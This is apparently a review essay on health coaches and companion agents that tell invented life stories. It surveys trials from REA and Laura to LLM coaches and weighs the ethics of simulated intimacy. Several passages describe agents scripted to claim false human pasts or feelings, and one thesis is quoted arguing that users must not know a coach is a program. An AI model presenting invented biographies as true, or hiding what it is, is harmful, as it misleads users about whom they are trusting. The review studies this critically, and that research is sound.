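# Health coaches and companion agents that tell invented stories: effects on trust and the ethics of simulated intimacy

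## Relational agents and the reasons for giving them invented stories

Some computer programs that coach people about their health or keep them company tell users stories about a life the program never had. An early one was an animated exercise counsellor that researchers at Northeastern University in Boston built in the late 2000s. Adults aged 55 and over talked with it on their home computers, up to once a day, about how much they were walking. The counsellor also told them stories about a fictional woman's past as if it were its own. The developers hoped the stories would keep people coming back through months of otherwise repetitive check-ins, but worried that users would come to think the counsellor was dishonest.

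The hope raises a question of evidence, which is whether such stories change how far people trust an agent, how often they use it, and what they do about their health. The worry raises the question of whether a program that talks this way deceives or wrongs people, even those who know it is a program. Most of the experiments that isolate the effect of the stories are small and predate large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and compose their own replies, whereas older agents recited scripts.

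### Terms and measures

An embodied conversational agent is a computer character with a face or body, on a screen or in virtual reality, that converses through speech or text and gesture. Bickmore and Cassell argued in *Relational Agents* (2001) that the body is useful because gaze and posture regulate turn-taking and signal attention and liking. Bickmore's doctoral thesis (2003), whose main title is also *Relational Agents*, defines a relational agent as one designed to build and keep a social and emotional relationship with its user over many sessions. Persistence is central to this definition, so the agent has to remember earlier meetings and manage expectations about later ones. It need not look human, and the thesis allows for robots, pets and even jewellery. A companion agent is a chatbot, character or robot whose main purpose is company or emotional support, whereas a health coach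 builds a relationship to serve another goal.

A backstory is the invented biography that an agent presents as its own, and a vignette is a short story within a conversation. In one vignette from *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016), an animated character recalls queuing at college for a football player's autograph. This is a first-person story. It would be a third-person story if the character said the same events had happened to an acquaintance. Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself, but for an agent it can only mean producing sentences of that form. Gossip is evaluative talk, kind or unkind, about someone who is absent.

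Researchers measure the effects of all this mostly by questionnaire.

| Term | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | A sense of connection and mutual attention in a conversation | Ratings from 1 to 5 of statements such as "I felt I had a connection with my partner" |
| Working alliance | The bond between counsellor and client, and their agreement on goals and tasks | The Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from psychotherapy |
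| Performance trust | Confidence that the agent is competent | Ratings of its knowledge or reliability |
| Moral trust | Confidence that the agent is honest and well-meaning | Ratings of honesty or trustworthiness, sometimes a single question |
| Self-disclosure by the user | How much personal information the user gives away | The user's own rating of how personal the answers were; the length of the answers |
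| Engagement | How much a person chooses to use a system over time | Days with a conversation, time until the person drops out, stated wish to continue |

The working alliance matters to health coaching because, as Bickmore recounts, it correlates in human therapy with days of abstinence, taking prescribed medication and staying in treatment. Using the same questionnaire with a character on a screen doesn't show that the same correlations hold there. Engagement is also separate from change in health behaviour, since a person can look forward to a coach's stories every morning without walking any further than before.

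The measures also record the relationship only from the user's side. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, notes that earlier research did not examine whether anything in the system supports what an agent claims about the relationship. A high score for moral trust therefore shows that a user believes an agent is honest, but not whether that belief is correct.

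### From an estate agent to language models

Work on relational agents begins with REA, short for Real Estate Agent, a life-size character that researchers at the MIT Media Lab projected onto a screen around 2000. Cameras tracked the head and hands of a user standing in front of the screen, and a microphone picked up speech. REA conducted the first interview with someone looking for a home. The designers chose this task because human real estate agents make so much small talk before getting to business.

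In *Small Talk and Conversational Storytelling In Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, a plan from 1999, Bickmore and Cassell wrote that a story could help REA keep the conversation going, show expertise, draw out the client, persuade, or answer a question in a livelier way. They ruled out tall tales and adopted a linguist's definition of a conversational story as a narrative of events that did take place. Yet one of their sample lines has REA falsely say, "I just bought a wonderful home in Cambridge," to lead into asking where the client wants to look. They seem to have invented this autobiography without planning to, because it was a natural way to word a friendly remark.

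The working version chose its remarks by arithmetic. Each topic carried numbers for how invasive it was, low for the weather and high for money. Bickmore's thesis gives the formulas for three running estimates of closeness between REA and the user, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- depth = the highest minimum invasiveness among topics raised so far ÷ the highest invasiveness of any topic in the system
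- breadth = topics already discussed ÷ all topics
- solidarity = conversational moves REA has made ÷ all the moves it could make

Before each utterance the program scored the candidates for their threat to the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the social standing a person claims in an encounter. Asking a stranger about their bank balance is a threat to face. The score was a weighted sum:

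threat = 5.0 × (how far the topic's invasiveness exceeds the current depth) + 1.0 × (a penalty for a story, question or statement that comes before solidarity has reached a set minimum) + 2.2 × (how sharply the topic breaks with the talk so far)

A high score counted against an utterance. In a sample dialogue, REA asks about bedrooms and the subway and remarks that Boston has become more expensive before asking what the client can afford. The program measured closeness as solidarity, which rose with every move REA made. Bickmore and Cassell explain that for many small-talk remarks, the program ignored the content of the user's answer.

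They tested the idea on 18 people, mostly students, comparing REA with a version that made no small talk. A hidden operator ran REA from scripts that matched the planner's output. Small talk made essentially no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted the version with small talk more, and without small talk they trusted REA less than introverts did (F = 4.5, p < .05). The researchers also measured how much of the gap between what a participant could afford each month and the asking price the participant offered to close. Small talk had no significant effect on that share. With two versions and two personality types, there were only four or five participants per group, so the result for extroverts is fragile. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of stories about the self, since REA's small talk ranged from the microphone to the price of housing, though it did include one line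 about growing "so exhausted at the last sponsor meeting" that REA nearly lost its voice.

*Negotiated Collusion*, Cassell and Bickmore's fuller report of the work, also found that social language affected trust only for users with particular personality traits. In an article on how an interface can show the outward signs of trustworthiness, they set aside the question of how to make technology that deserves trust, which they thought only a builder's own morals could guide.

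According to the MIT Media Lab's description of the project, the next step was a fitness advisor that would show whether relationship-building helps people keep to an exercise programme. The advisor was Laura, an animated coach designed for daily conversations over a month. Bickmore's *Exercise Advisor Scripts* contains Laura's full dialogue, and little of it pretends to a human life. In the first session, Laura tells the user that it is just a computer character with limited capabilities. Users answer by picking from a menu, and some of the choices let them ask Laura about itself. Laura says that it lives in many places at once because it can be replicated, that it would probably like Japanese food if it could eat, and that it can't use the new athletic centre because it has no legs. Laura does claim feelings, however, and tells users who are happy with the arrangement that it really enjoys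 their time together too.

Some users wanted Laura to seem more human. One participant wished that it would answer as if it had a real person's life and stop mentioning the box that confined it, perhaps because trainees look for a role model in a trainer. The Northeastern counsellor, from the same line of research, did talk as if it had a human life.

Agents came to rely less on scripts over time. *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues, 2019) describes a voice agent that took most of its utterances from a neural network trained on Twitter posts, but used prewritten lines when it recognised one of 165 kinds of request. Current coaches run entirely on LLMs. GPTCoach, which Joerke, Vainio and colleagues described in 2025, follows the opening conversation of an established coaching programme, uses motivational interviewing (a counselling style that draws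 out the client's own reasons for change) and can consult data from the user's wearable device. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) reports a blind comparison in which 31 people talked to two coaches based on Google's Gemini, one purpose-built and the other given only a general instruction to act as a helpful personal coach.

Companion agents developed in a similar way. The makers of XiaoIce, a social chatbot, optimised it for long-term engagement with a very large population, and users of the companion app Replika form relationships that deepen through self-disclosure much as human ones do, according to the studies that *Where the Evidence Lives* reviews. With an LLM, a backstory can be as short as a phrase. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) prints the instructions for InteLLA, a chatbot that makes five minutes of small talk with university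 students. They describe it as a friendly and understanding "24-year-old chatbot" and give it no other biography. Unlike with Laura, no writer has decided in advance what InteLLA should say if a student asks where it went to school.

### Theories that predict an effect

The broadest reason to expect such stories to have an effect is that people respond socially to computers. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Among the results Bickmore describes, people judged a computer's performance more politely when that same computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did. They also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices, typically without being aware of it. If this is right, a computer's first-person story should prompt some of the same responses as a human's, whatever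 the listener believes about the teller, and knowing that the counsellor is a cartoon might offer little protection. But the theory is vague about how humanlike a computer must be to prompt these responses. In one experiment Bickmore reviews, giving an interface a persona did not by itself make the computer seem more trustworthy.

A narrower prediction comes from social penetration theory, which holds that relationships grow as two people exchange information, starting with safe topics and moving towards private ones. People tend to answer a disclosure with one of similar subject and depth, and they like those who confide in them. Bickmore and Cassell cite a 1998 study by Youngme Moon of Harvard Business School, in which a text program made reciprocal and gradually deeper disclosures. Users told it more intimate things, found it more attractive, and were more likely to buy a product from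 it. A health coach can put such disclosures to better use than selling, since it can't help with an obstacle that the user hasn't mentioned. But the theory doesn't fully fit machines. A person who confides in someone shows trust, because the listener might respond badly, whereas a program that describes its failed marriage risks nothing. If users still open up to the program, they must be responding to the form of what it says.

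Liking an adviser may also matter less for important decisions. Bickmore's thesis draws on the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, in which a source's likeability and trustworthiness influence decisions of low personal importance but have little or no effect on those of high importance. If the model is right, a charming backstory might persuade someone to try a new walking route but have very little effect on someone deciding whether to change their diet after a heart attack.

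The investment model of relationships, which the psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed to explain why couples stay together, can also be applied to why people stay with a coach. In the model, commitment rises with the benefits a person gets from a relationship and with what they have already put into it, and falls with the drawbacks and the appeal of the alternatives. Suppose a coach spends Tuesday's session on its sister's first long race and stops with the sister limping at the halfway mark. The story is entertaining, which is a benefit. The drawbacks are a few minutes at the computer and perhaps some irritation. The listener has invested a week of attention in the sister's training and has to return on Wednesday to hear how the race ends. No alternative, such as a pedometer or a leaflet, can supply the ending. The drawbacks are small and the other three factors favour another session, so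 the model predicts that the listener will come back. It doesn't predict whether they will go for a walk, because none of the four factors bears on that.

The last theory places the fewest demands on a story's content. In 1923 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski coined the term "phatic communion" for talk in which "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words", and the linguist Roman Jakobson later counted keeping the channel of communication open among the basic functions of language. A coach has to keep users in contact for months if its advice is to reach them. Bickmore and Cassell add that people may tolerate an irrelevant story if it entertains them enough, which could be why the early chatbots told stories whenever they could.

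All the theories imply that stories should help, but they give uneven support to *invented first-person* stories. A joke or a true anecdote about somebody else would also keep a channel open, and a cliffhanger works in a serial that everyone knows is fiction. Only reciprocity requires the agent to talk about itself, and Laura's remarks about its missing legs already do this. The case for giving an agent a human past rests on the idea that people respond more fully to characters that seem more human.

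### Five principles in conflict

Nasihati Gilani and colleagues distilled the advice in this literature into five principles for the stories a virtual human tells:

1. **Be human.** The character should resemble a person as closely as possible, and so should have a human identity and tell stories about human life.
2. **Talk about yourself.** First-person stories are more intimate, help the listener get to know the teller, and invite disclosure in return.
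3. **Be real.** Stories should be authentic or at least believable, because a teller who seems fake loses the listener's trust.
4. **Be interesting.** Unusual stories hold attention better than everyday ones, and a non-human point of view is unusual.
5. **Don't gossip.** A story about a third person can sound like gossip if it is too personal.

Some of the support for the principles comes from museums. Almost 97 per cent of the questions that visitors to one exhibit asked Sergeant Blackwell, a virtual soldier, treated him from a human-centred view, and only about 3 per cent were about the technology. This shows which questions a character will have to answer, not which answers people like, though designers have read it as a reason to make characters human. Visitors to another museum also asked the virtual guides Ada and Grace about their tastes and biography. The guides had openly artificial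 backstories and joked that their favourite food was (computer) chips, and they were popular.

The conflict appears, for example, when a user asks an exercise coach, "Do you play sports?", one of the ice-breaker questions that Nasihati Gilani and colleagues gave their participants. The coach could answer that it played tennis at college, tore a ligament, and got fit again by walking. This answer gives the coach a human history and offers the role model that Laura's user had felt was missing. But the story is false, and the coach claims credit for a recovery that never happened.

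If the coach says the injury happened to a friend, it no longer gets undeserved credit, but an invented friend makes the story no more real than before. If the friend exists, the torn ligament and the months of getting out of breath on the stairs are private, and the coach is gossiping. Using the story of a real person who had agreed to its telling would solve this, but the story would no longer disclose anything about the coach.

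The coach could instead answer as Laura would have, by saying that it has no legs and that its interest in sport is second-hand. That answer is true, tells the user something about the coach, and is more unusual than tennis. But someone with a bad knee has little to learn from a character that has no knees. Giving the character a machine identity doesn't guarantee truth either. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues wrote a version of the autograph story for an openly artificial character, which keeps conversation logs instead of an autograph but still says it was pleasantly surprised at how down to earth the football player was.

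On the evidence then available, the researchers favoured human-like first-person stories. Listeners had talked to the exercise counsellor more when it told the stories as its own, and they had not rated it more dishonest. The researchers' own experiment leaned the same way. They found nothing to support the third principle. However, that principle is about rapport. It warns against stories that listeners will see through, so the story of the tennis player's torn ligament would satisfy it as long as nobody doubted it.

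## Trials of relationship-building in health coaching

Most trials of friendly health coaches have tested several friendly behaviours together. Researchers compare a coach that makes small talk, sympathises, jokes and calls people by name with one that gives the same advice plainly. A life story is at most one of the behaviours tested, and often it isn't included. The trials are still relevant to the case for stories, which rests on two assumptions that could each be wrong. One is that a closer relationship keeps people using a coach, and the other is that people who keep using it change their habits.

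### A month with Laura

The FitTrack trial tested Laura, the animated exercise advisor from MIT. Bickmore's thesis reports that 101 people started the trial, most of them students, with an average age of 25. Bickmore analysed 91 of them, leaving out seven who didn't finish the first week, two who had worked out what the experiment was comparing, and one who had technical problems. Everyone wore a pedometer, recorded their daily activity, saw charts of their progress and could read web pages about walking. The 31 people in the control group got nothing more. Another 27 talked for three to five minutes a day with a non-relational Laura, and 33 talked with a relational one.

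Both Lauras asked about exercise, followed up on the last commitment and asked for a new one. A sample conversation with the non-relational Laura goes straight from "Hi!" to questions about sport. In the relational sample, the user has the flu. Laura says it is sorry, asks whether the user has seen a doctor, suggests a short walk once she feels well enough, and then asks what she is studying. Bickmore gradually increased the small talk and humour over the first seven sessions, because a human helper and a client usually form an alliance within about that many.

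| Measure | Control | Non-relational Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura, day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Whole alliance score, day 27 (1 to 7) | – | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose the warmer goodbye | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days logged in, out of 30 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 17.6 |
| Minutes of activity a day, days 22 to 30 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
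| Steps a day, days 22 to 30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |

Of the three parts of the Working Alliance Inventory, only the bond score differed significantly between the two Lauras, at one week (p = .043) and at four (p = .014). The overall alliance score did not differ significantly at either point. Bickmore used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .086 at one week. Other signs of a relationship were clearer. People who had the relational Laura liked it more and were keener to keep working with it. In the last session, the menu offered "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you," and the share who chose the second was twice as large with the relational Laura as with the other.

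None of this measurably changed how often people logged in or how much they exercised. Too few people dropped out for a comparison of retention. Over the last nine days, users of the non-relational Laura walked about 900 steps a day more than users of the relational one, though chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Average minutes of activity didn't rise significantly over the month in any of the three groups. One reason is that, before the programme began, 54 of the 91 participants already reported exceeding its goal of half an hour of activity a day.

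Either version of Laura may have helped the people who did need to move more. Among the 46 least active participants, those with Laura reached half an hour of activity on between five and six days from day 22 to day 30, compared with 3.4 days in the control group (p = .022). The two versions did about equally well. This subgroup comparison is weaker than a normal randomised one because Bickmore chose the subgroup partly by how active people were in the first week of the programme, when Laura could already have influenced them.

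It would have been surprising if a trial of this size had found that the relationship affected exercise. Bickmore cites a meta-analysis of 24 psychotherapy studies that put the association between alliance and outcome at 0.26. Suppose that this is a correlation, that all of it is causal, and that it holds for exercise coaching too. The relational Laura's advantage in bond on day 27 was about 0.3 standard deviations, so the expected gain in exercise is

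0.3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

A trial would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain that small, and FitTrack had about 30. Its result is evidence against a large benefit from the relationship but provides almost no evidence about a small one. Bickmore adds that Laura only appeared to negotiate. The goal stayed at 30 minutes and 10,000 steps a day whatever the user said, so there was little reason to expect the task and goal parts of the alliance to improve.

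The interviews suggest that a relationship with a coach can also have opposing effects. Several people exercised because they knew Laura would ask about it, while others liked being able to admit a bad day without a scolding. One user of the relational Laura avoided the question by not logging in until they had met the goal. Any gains in activity didn't last. Two weeks after the programme ended, 63 per cent of those who completed the study were at or below their starting level, although for many the final questionnaire covered the Thanksgiving holiday.

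### Getting people to come back

Participants most often complained that Laura was repetitive. Some could predict its lines within a week, and several said this reduced their motivation. The relational Laura had more varied dialogue than the non-relational one, so part of its appeal may have come from variety rather than warmth.

Researchers at Northeastern University later tested the effect of variety alone on 24 people aged 55 to 75, using an animated exercise counsellor called Karen. In one version, Karen used the same wording in every session, including "Congratulations. Looks like mission accomplished on the exercise." In the other, her wording, the order of topics and the scene behind her changed from day to day. After two to five months, everyone still taking part switched to the other version.

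People were more likely to talk to Karen on any given day when the conversations varied. However, they walked more when the conversations were repetitive, although their step counts also fell faster over time in that version. The researchers suggested that identical feedback may help to form a habit, or that people took the programme less seriously when it was more fun. The trial had too few participants to establish either explanation, but its results are a reason not to treat how often people use a coach as a measure of its effect on their health. Telling a new story every day also makes a coach more varied, so any extra visits might be due to the novelty.

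A physical body can also keep people using a coach. In 2008 Cory Kidd reported a trial of Autom, a weight-loss coach made of a touch screen with a robotic head on top that followed the user with its eyes. Kidd gave 15 people Autom, 15 an equivalent touch-screen computer without the head, and 15 a paper diary, and asked them all to record what they ate for four weeks, with the option of two more. People used Autom for an average of 50.6 days, the computer for 36.2 and the paper diary for 26.7. Autom's average is longer than the six weeks on offer, so some people must have kept using it past the planned end. Autom also scored higher than the computer on the Working Alliance Inventory. The comparison with the computer suggests that the head added about two weeks of use, which is a large effect to find with 15 people per group. These figures don't measure weight loss.

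Another approach, which needs no pretence of friendship, is to ask people outright to keep using the system. An agent that encouraged people with schizophrenia to take their medication explained from the first conversation why daily use mattered. It showed users a chart of how regularly they had talked to it, helped with obstacles such as forgetting, and ended each session by getting them to commit to a time for the next. Bickmore and Pfeifer reported in 2008 that 20 patients talked to it on an average of 65.8 per cent of the available days, and nine of them did so at least 25 times in a month. The study was not a randomised trial, so it can't show how much of this use was due to the requests.

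### Friendliness that failed or backfired

Small talk can weaken the advice that follows it. In *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, Schulman and Bickmore had 47 adults talk once with a coach called Elizabeth, which appeared either as text or as an animated character. With some participants, Elizabeth gave its name and left. With the rest, it first chatted for about 20 turns, asking how they were and disclosing that it was "only a couple of years old". Everyone then received the same argument for regular exercise. Participants ranked ten considerations before and after the argument, according to how much each would affect a decision to take up exercise.

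The researchers scored the rankings from 1 to 10, with higher scores for people who gave more weight to the benefits. Without small talk, scores rose by 0.41 for the text coach and 0.83 for the animated one. With small talk, they rose by 0.20 for the text coach and fell by 0.03 for the animated one (p = .03 for the effect of small talk). Yet the people who had made small talk with the animated Elizabeth rated its argument higher than any other group did. Across all participants, those who felt a stronger bond with Elizabeth thought better of the argument (a correlation of 0.45), but their attitudes did not change more than other people's.

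Schulman and Bickmore explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, arguing that exercise matters too much to many people for a coach's charm to sway them. In interviews, many participants said they had relied on their own experience of exercise. The small talk also didn't raise the bond score, so the experiment doesn't show that a real bond makes people harder to persuade. A few minutes of chat with a stranger may simply have distracted the participants.

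A Dutch trial with a text coach found no benefit from friendliness over three weeks, and an apparent disadvantage to making the coach look human. Cohen Rodrigues, de Buisonjé and colleagues (2024), in *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change*, recruited 121 people aged 18 to 30 for a walking app whose coach sent daily exercises. Participants got both, one or neither of two sets of cues. The visual set was a picture of a young, healthy-looking woman, emoticons, a human tone of voice and a delay before each reply. The relational set was empathy, small talk, humour, self-disclosure and talk about the working relationship.

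Alliance scores did not differ significantly between the four groups, but adherence did. The median participant completed the day's conversation on 14 of the 21 days when the coach had no human cues and on 16 when it had only relational ones. The median was 7 days with visual cues alone and 6 with both sets. The researchers had not told participants whether the coach was a person or a program. They suspect that the face led people to expect a person, and that the scripted replies then fell short of that expectation. That is plausible, but they didn't ask participants what they had expected, and the artificial delays might have irritated people whether they thought a person or a program was typing.

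Participants who reported a better alliance used the app on more days. Cohen Rodrigues and colleagues take this as evidence that a good alliance improves adherence, but they measured the alliance only once, after the three weeks were over, so people may have warmed to the coach because they had used it a lot. Also, 41 of the 121 participants have no alliance score, probably including many who had given up on the app. Step counts rose whichever version people had. Too few participants supplied enough data to compare the versions properly, and the trial had no group without a coach, so it can't show whether the app caused the rise.

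### Whether smokers called Sam a friend

Trials like these measure the relationship only as a score. In a much larger study from Delft University of Technology, *Attitudes Toward a Virtual Smoking Cessation Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), smokers completed five short sessions with Sam, a text coach that set them tasks to prepare for quitting. Afterwards, 500 of them rated their relationship with Sam from −5 (stranger) to 5 (friend) and explained their ratings.

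Participants' average rating of Sam as a friend was 0.46, barely above neutral, while their willingness to continue with Sam averaged 2.42 on a similar scale. So people can want to keep a coach they don't regard as a friend, and some said that friendship wasn't necessary. Willingness to continue correlated with how motivated people felt to do Sam's activities (0.48) and how easy they found them (0.33). One participant valued Sam not being a person, because nobody they knew would find out what they had said. These results come only from people who stayed to the end, out of 1,406 who began the study's screening and questionnaires, and the study had no less friendly version of Sam for comparison.

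Ali analysed the same answers in a bachelor's thesis, *Acceptance of a virtual coach for quitting smoking*, to see what was associated with high ratings. Smokers who praised Sam's character felt closer to it (a correlation of 0.45), and those who found it impersonal felt less close (−0.26). Those who described Sam as plainly artificial gave much lower ratings, while those who described it as a person gave somewhat higher ones. Ali concludes that seeing the coach as human leads to a closer relationship, and that users "must not be aware" that it is made of code.

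The data can't support advice to hide that Sam is a program. Ali counted an answer as treating Sam as human if, for instance, it called Sam "he", and people may well use "he" because they already like a coach. Several smokers felt warmly towards Sam while saying they knew it was a program. Albers and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same 500 people. They recommend that a coach tell users more about itself, but insist that users need to know it isn't human.

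The researchers didn't test the recommendation about self-disclosure, and the smokers' answers only partly support it. Some smokers who found Sam impersonal said they didn't know Sam, which a backstory might fix. Others complained that Sam didn't know them, a problem a coach can fix only by asking questions and remembering the answers.

### Coaches built on language models

Coaches built on LLMs can respond to what a person says, which the scripted coaches often failed to do. *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)* (Lim, 2025) describes two generations of them. In a study published in 2024, Lim and colleagues used GPT-4 to run animated coaches that people met through a virtual-reality headset, first for a get-to-know-you conversation and then for one about physical health. Participants felt that they were in the same place as the coach. Eye tracking showed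 that they tended to look more at a coach of the opposite gender during the health conversation. The study mainly tested whether the method was feasible.

The 2025 experiment varied the coach's body language. Thirty adults each had six sessions with a coach that ran on GPT-4o, with instructions based on motivational interviewing. For one group, the coach made eye contact, smiled while listening and gestured while talking. For the other, it looked slightly downwards and moved little more than its lips and eyelids. Both coaches used the same language model and instructions, so the groups differed in fewer ways than FitTrack's, where both words and gestures changed.

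People looked at the livelier coach for a larger share of the time in all six sessions. Lim treats gaze as a sign of attentiveness, though a moving figure that looks back at people would draw their eyes anyway. Attentiveness and rapport in the first two sessions were the most promising predictors of satisfaction at the end. Participants also felt that they benefited more as the sessions went on, particularly with the livelier coach. This is encouraging for a coaching programme, but it reflects how participants felt about the sessions and does not measure their health.

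The coach in both groups was called Dr. Lauren Smith. An invented name and title are a small piece of backstory, and the title might well affect how much people trust health advice. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the title was the same for everyone.

### Why a package can't credit the stories

The same difficulty affects every trial here that changed several things at once. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the version of the coach they get, so a difference in results shows only the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. Bickmore lists nine relational techniques for Laura: small talk, humour, talk about the relationship, references to future meetings, words such as "we", pleasure at seeing the user, use of the user's name, politeness and empathy. The list doesn't include stories. Laura did tell some, but they were about other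 people who had overcome obstacles to exercise and were meant to pass on tips. FitTrack therefore offers no evidence about a coach with an invented past, although it is the obvious trial to cite for the value of relationships with coaches.

Adding life stories to such a package wouldn't show what effect the stories had on their own. Suppose a coach's empathy raised the bond score by 0.5 points and its stories lowered it by 0.2. A trial of both would show a gain of 0.3, and a designer might credit the stories with some of it. A package with no overall effect is just as hard to interpret. In the Dutch trial, self-disclosure might have helped while the jokes did harm, or neither might have made any difference.

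The effects of relationship-building techniques may not simply add up. In Schulman and Bickmore's experiment, small talk improved people's opinion of the argument when an animated character presented it, but worsened their opinion when it was presented as text. A story could likewise help an animated coach but sound absurd in a text message. Testing every combination of Laura's nine techniques would take 2⁹ = 512 versions of the coach, and adding stories would double that to 1,024.

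A trial that tests only the effect of stories needs just two versions of the coach, as long as they differ in nothing else. Comparing a coach that tells stories with one that tells none isn't quite enough, because the storytelling coach would also talk longer and have more variety. A cleaner comparison would be to give both groups the same stories and change only whose life they describe, as the Northeastern researchers did with the counsellor that told a fictional woman's past as its own.

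## Trials of coaches with invented life stories

One of Laura's users had wished for a coach that answered as if it had a real person's life. Many researchers felt that an agent crosses an ethical boundary when it talks about its childhood home or a fight with its spouse, and they expected users to feel cheated. The Northeastern trial, published in 2009 and again in 2010, arose from this disagreement about what users want and was the first to study it systematically.

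### One life story told in two ways

The researchers had a standing group of up to 30 people using the counsellor. They could change its script remotely, which let them start a new experiment without recruiting a new group. Over two years, 51 people held more than 10,000 conversations with it. The researchers paid participants a dollar for each day they completed a conversation, contacted people who had missed five days, and dropped anyone who missed 14 in a row. Participants also wore pedometers that stored up to six weeks of step counts, so a day's steps weren't lost if someone skipped a conversation.

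Daily stories take a lot of writing. Bickmore credits the writer Laura Packer with many of FitTrack's exercise stories. The Northeastern group hoped eventually to run programmes lasting a year or more, and built a story generator that assembled each day's instalment from a stock of fragments, which was small for this trial.

Twenty-six people took part, 21 women and five men, aged 54 to 67. Fifteen were already using the counsellor and 11 were new. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a first-person version, in which the counsellor said, "I'd like to tell you some stories about myself." The other half heard a third-person version, in which it said the stories were about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor. The scripts otherwise differed in little except the pronouns. People heard the stories for between five and 37 days, with an average of 28.8.

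This is close to the clean comparison that the package trials lack, but the trial can't show whether stories are better than no stories, because every participant got stories.

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") how much they enjoyed the stories, how much they looked forward to talking to the counsellor, and how dishonest they felt the counsellor was. The computer logged the conversations, and pedometers counted their steps.

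| Outcome | First-person compared with third-person stories | Change over the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to the counsellor on a given day | More likely with first-person stories | Fell |
| Enjoying the stories | Higher with first-person stories | Fell by about 0.035 points a day |
| Looking forward to conversations | No significant difference; average 4.22 | Fell by about 0.017 points a day |
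| Feeling that the counsellor is dishonest | No significant difference; average 1.69 after the first conversation | No significant change |
| Steps a day | Higher with third-person stories | No significant change |

The result for conversations is the most useful for a designer because it records what people did rather than what they said. New participants talked to the counsellor more than existing participants did (p = .01), but adjusting for this didn't change which results were significant. The daily dollar can't explain the gap either, because both groups could earn it.

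Oddly, people talked to the first-person counsellor more but didn't look forward to it more. The researchers suggest that ratings were already so high that they left little room for a difference. They also say the question may not measure what makes people log in. That would be a problem for the many studies that measure engagement by asking people whether they would like to continue.

The appeal of the stories fell by 0.035 points a day, or about one point a month on the five-point scale. The researchers attribute this to repetition, because the generator kept reusing the same few fragments. The advantage of the first-person version did not change detectably during the trial, but five weeks is a short time to test a coach that is meant to last a year.

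### More conversation and less walking

The group that talked to the counsellor less walked more, but later accounts often omit this finding. The researchers' own 2009 abstract and the summary by Nasihati Gilani and colleagues both cover enjoyment, conversations and dishonesty but not steps. By contrast, *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a 2012 review, describes the Northeastern work on stories and varied dialogue as good for long-term engagement but bad for actual behaviour.

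The study of Karen's varied and repetitive dialogue had also found that people walked less with the version that made them keener to continue. Ten people began with the varied version and 14 with the repetitive one. Three dropped out of each group before the switch, and the other 18 then spent 126 days with the opposite version. Variety made people more likely to give the highest possible rating to their wish to continue. But the researchers estimated that the average participant walked 848 more steps a day with the repetitive version, which is about a sixth of the 5,000-step goal mentioned in one of Karen's sample lines.

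The 848-step figure is best read as the estimated difference between the versions at the start, because steps fell faster with the repetitive one. With varied dialogue, steps fell by an estimated 13.63 a day. If that continued steadily for 126 days, the loss would be about 1,700 steps, twice the initial difference. With either version of Karen, the gradual decline was a bigger problem than the initial difference.

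The study of varied dialogue supports the finding about walking better than the story trial does, because everyone who finished it tried both versions, so a few keen walkers could not tilt the comparison much. In the story trial, each person heard only one version, and with 13 people in a group, two or three dedicated walkers can raise the average a good deal. A significance test allows for such chance differences, but the researchers' model did not adjust for how much each person had walked before the stories began. If the first-person stories were slowly putting people off exercise, the gap should also have widened over the weeks. The researchers found no clear sign that it did, though the trial may have been too small to show it.

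Habit formation is one of the researchers' explanations for Karen's results, but it can't explain the story trial, because both groups in that trial heard equally varied dialogue. The researchers also suggested that people took the programme less seriously, which could explain the results of both experiments. A negative dose–response relationship, in which talking to a coach more often makes people exercise less, could also explain both.

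A dose–response effect, in which more talking leads to less walking, would be strange because a few minutes at a computer take up little of the time available for walking. In another Northeastern experiment, 25 people reported their exercise for 40 days to either an animated character or a text interface. They were more likely to start a session when they had exercised more, and with the character this tendency grew stronger over time. People may therefore talk to the coach more when they walk more, because the coach is more pleasant to face after a good day. Frequent talk could still reduce walking, but checking whether frequent talkers walk less is not enough to detect that effect.

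In a far larger trial, people used a computer programme more when it included a relational agent, and they exercised no less. Velicer, Redding and colleagues report twelve-month results for 1,639 people in *Using relational agents to increase engagement in computer-based interventions*. Adding the agent roughly tripled the number of sessions, from 0.048 to 0.142 a week. Exercise rates were 16.6 and 15.7 per cent in the two groups that had a programme, and 13.6 per cent in the control group. If more sessions were harmful in themselves, tripling them might have shown it. But the higher figure is still only about seven sessions a year, which is a poor guide to the effects of daily conversation. The trial also did not test stories on their own, because agents of this type combine storytelling with small talk, humour, empathy and praise, according to *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise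 and Sun Protection*.

The idea that people took the counsellor less seriously is easier to believe, although the researchers didn't measure seriousness. It fits Schulman and Bickmore's experiment, in which small talk weakened an argument for exercise. The third-person stories may also have been better at encouraging people to walk. A friend who works as an exercise counsellor could be a person who exercised despite bad weather and a busy week. Listeners knew that the animated counsellor had never walked anywhere, so its own success might have seemed less relevant to them. The researchers didn't test this, but a simple first step would be to ask listeners whose example they found useful.

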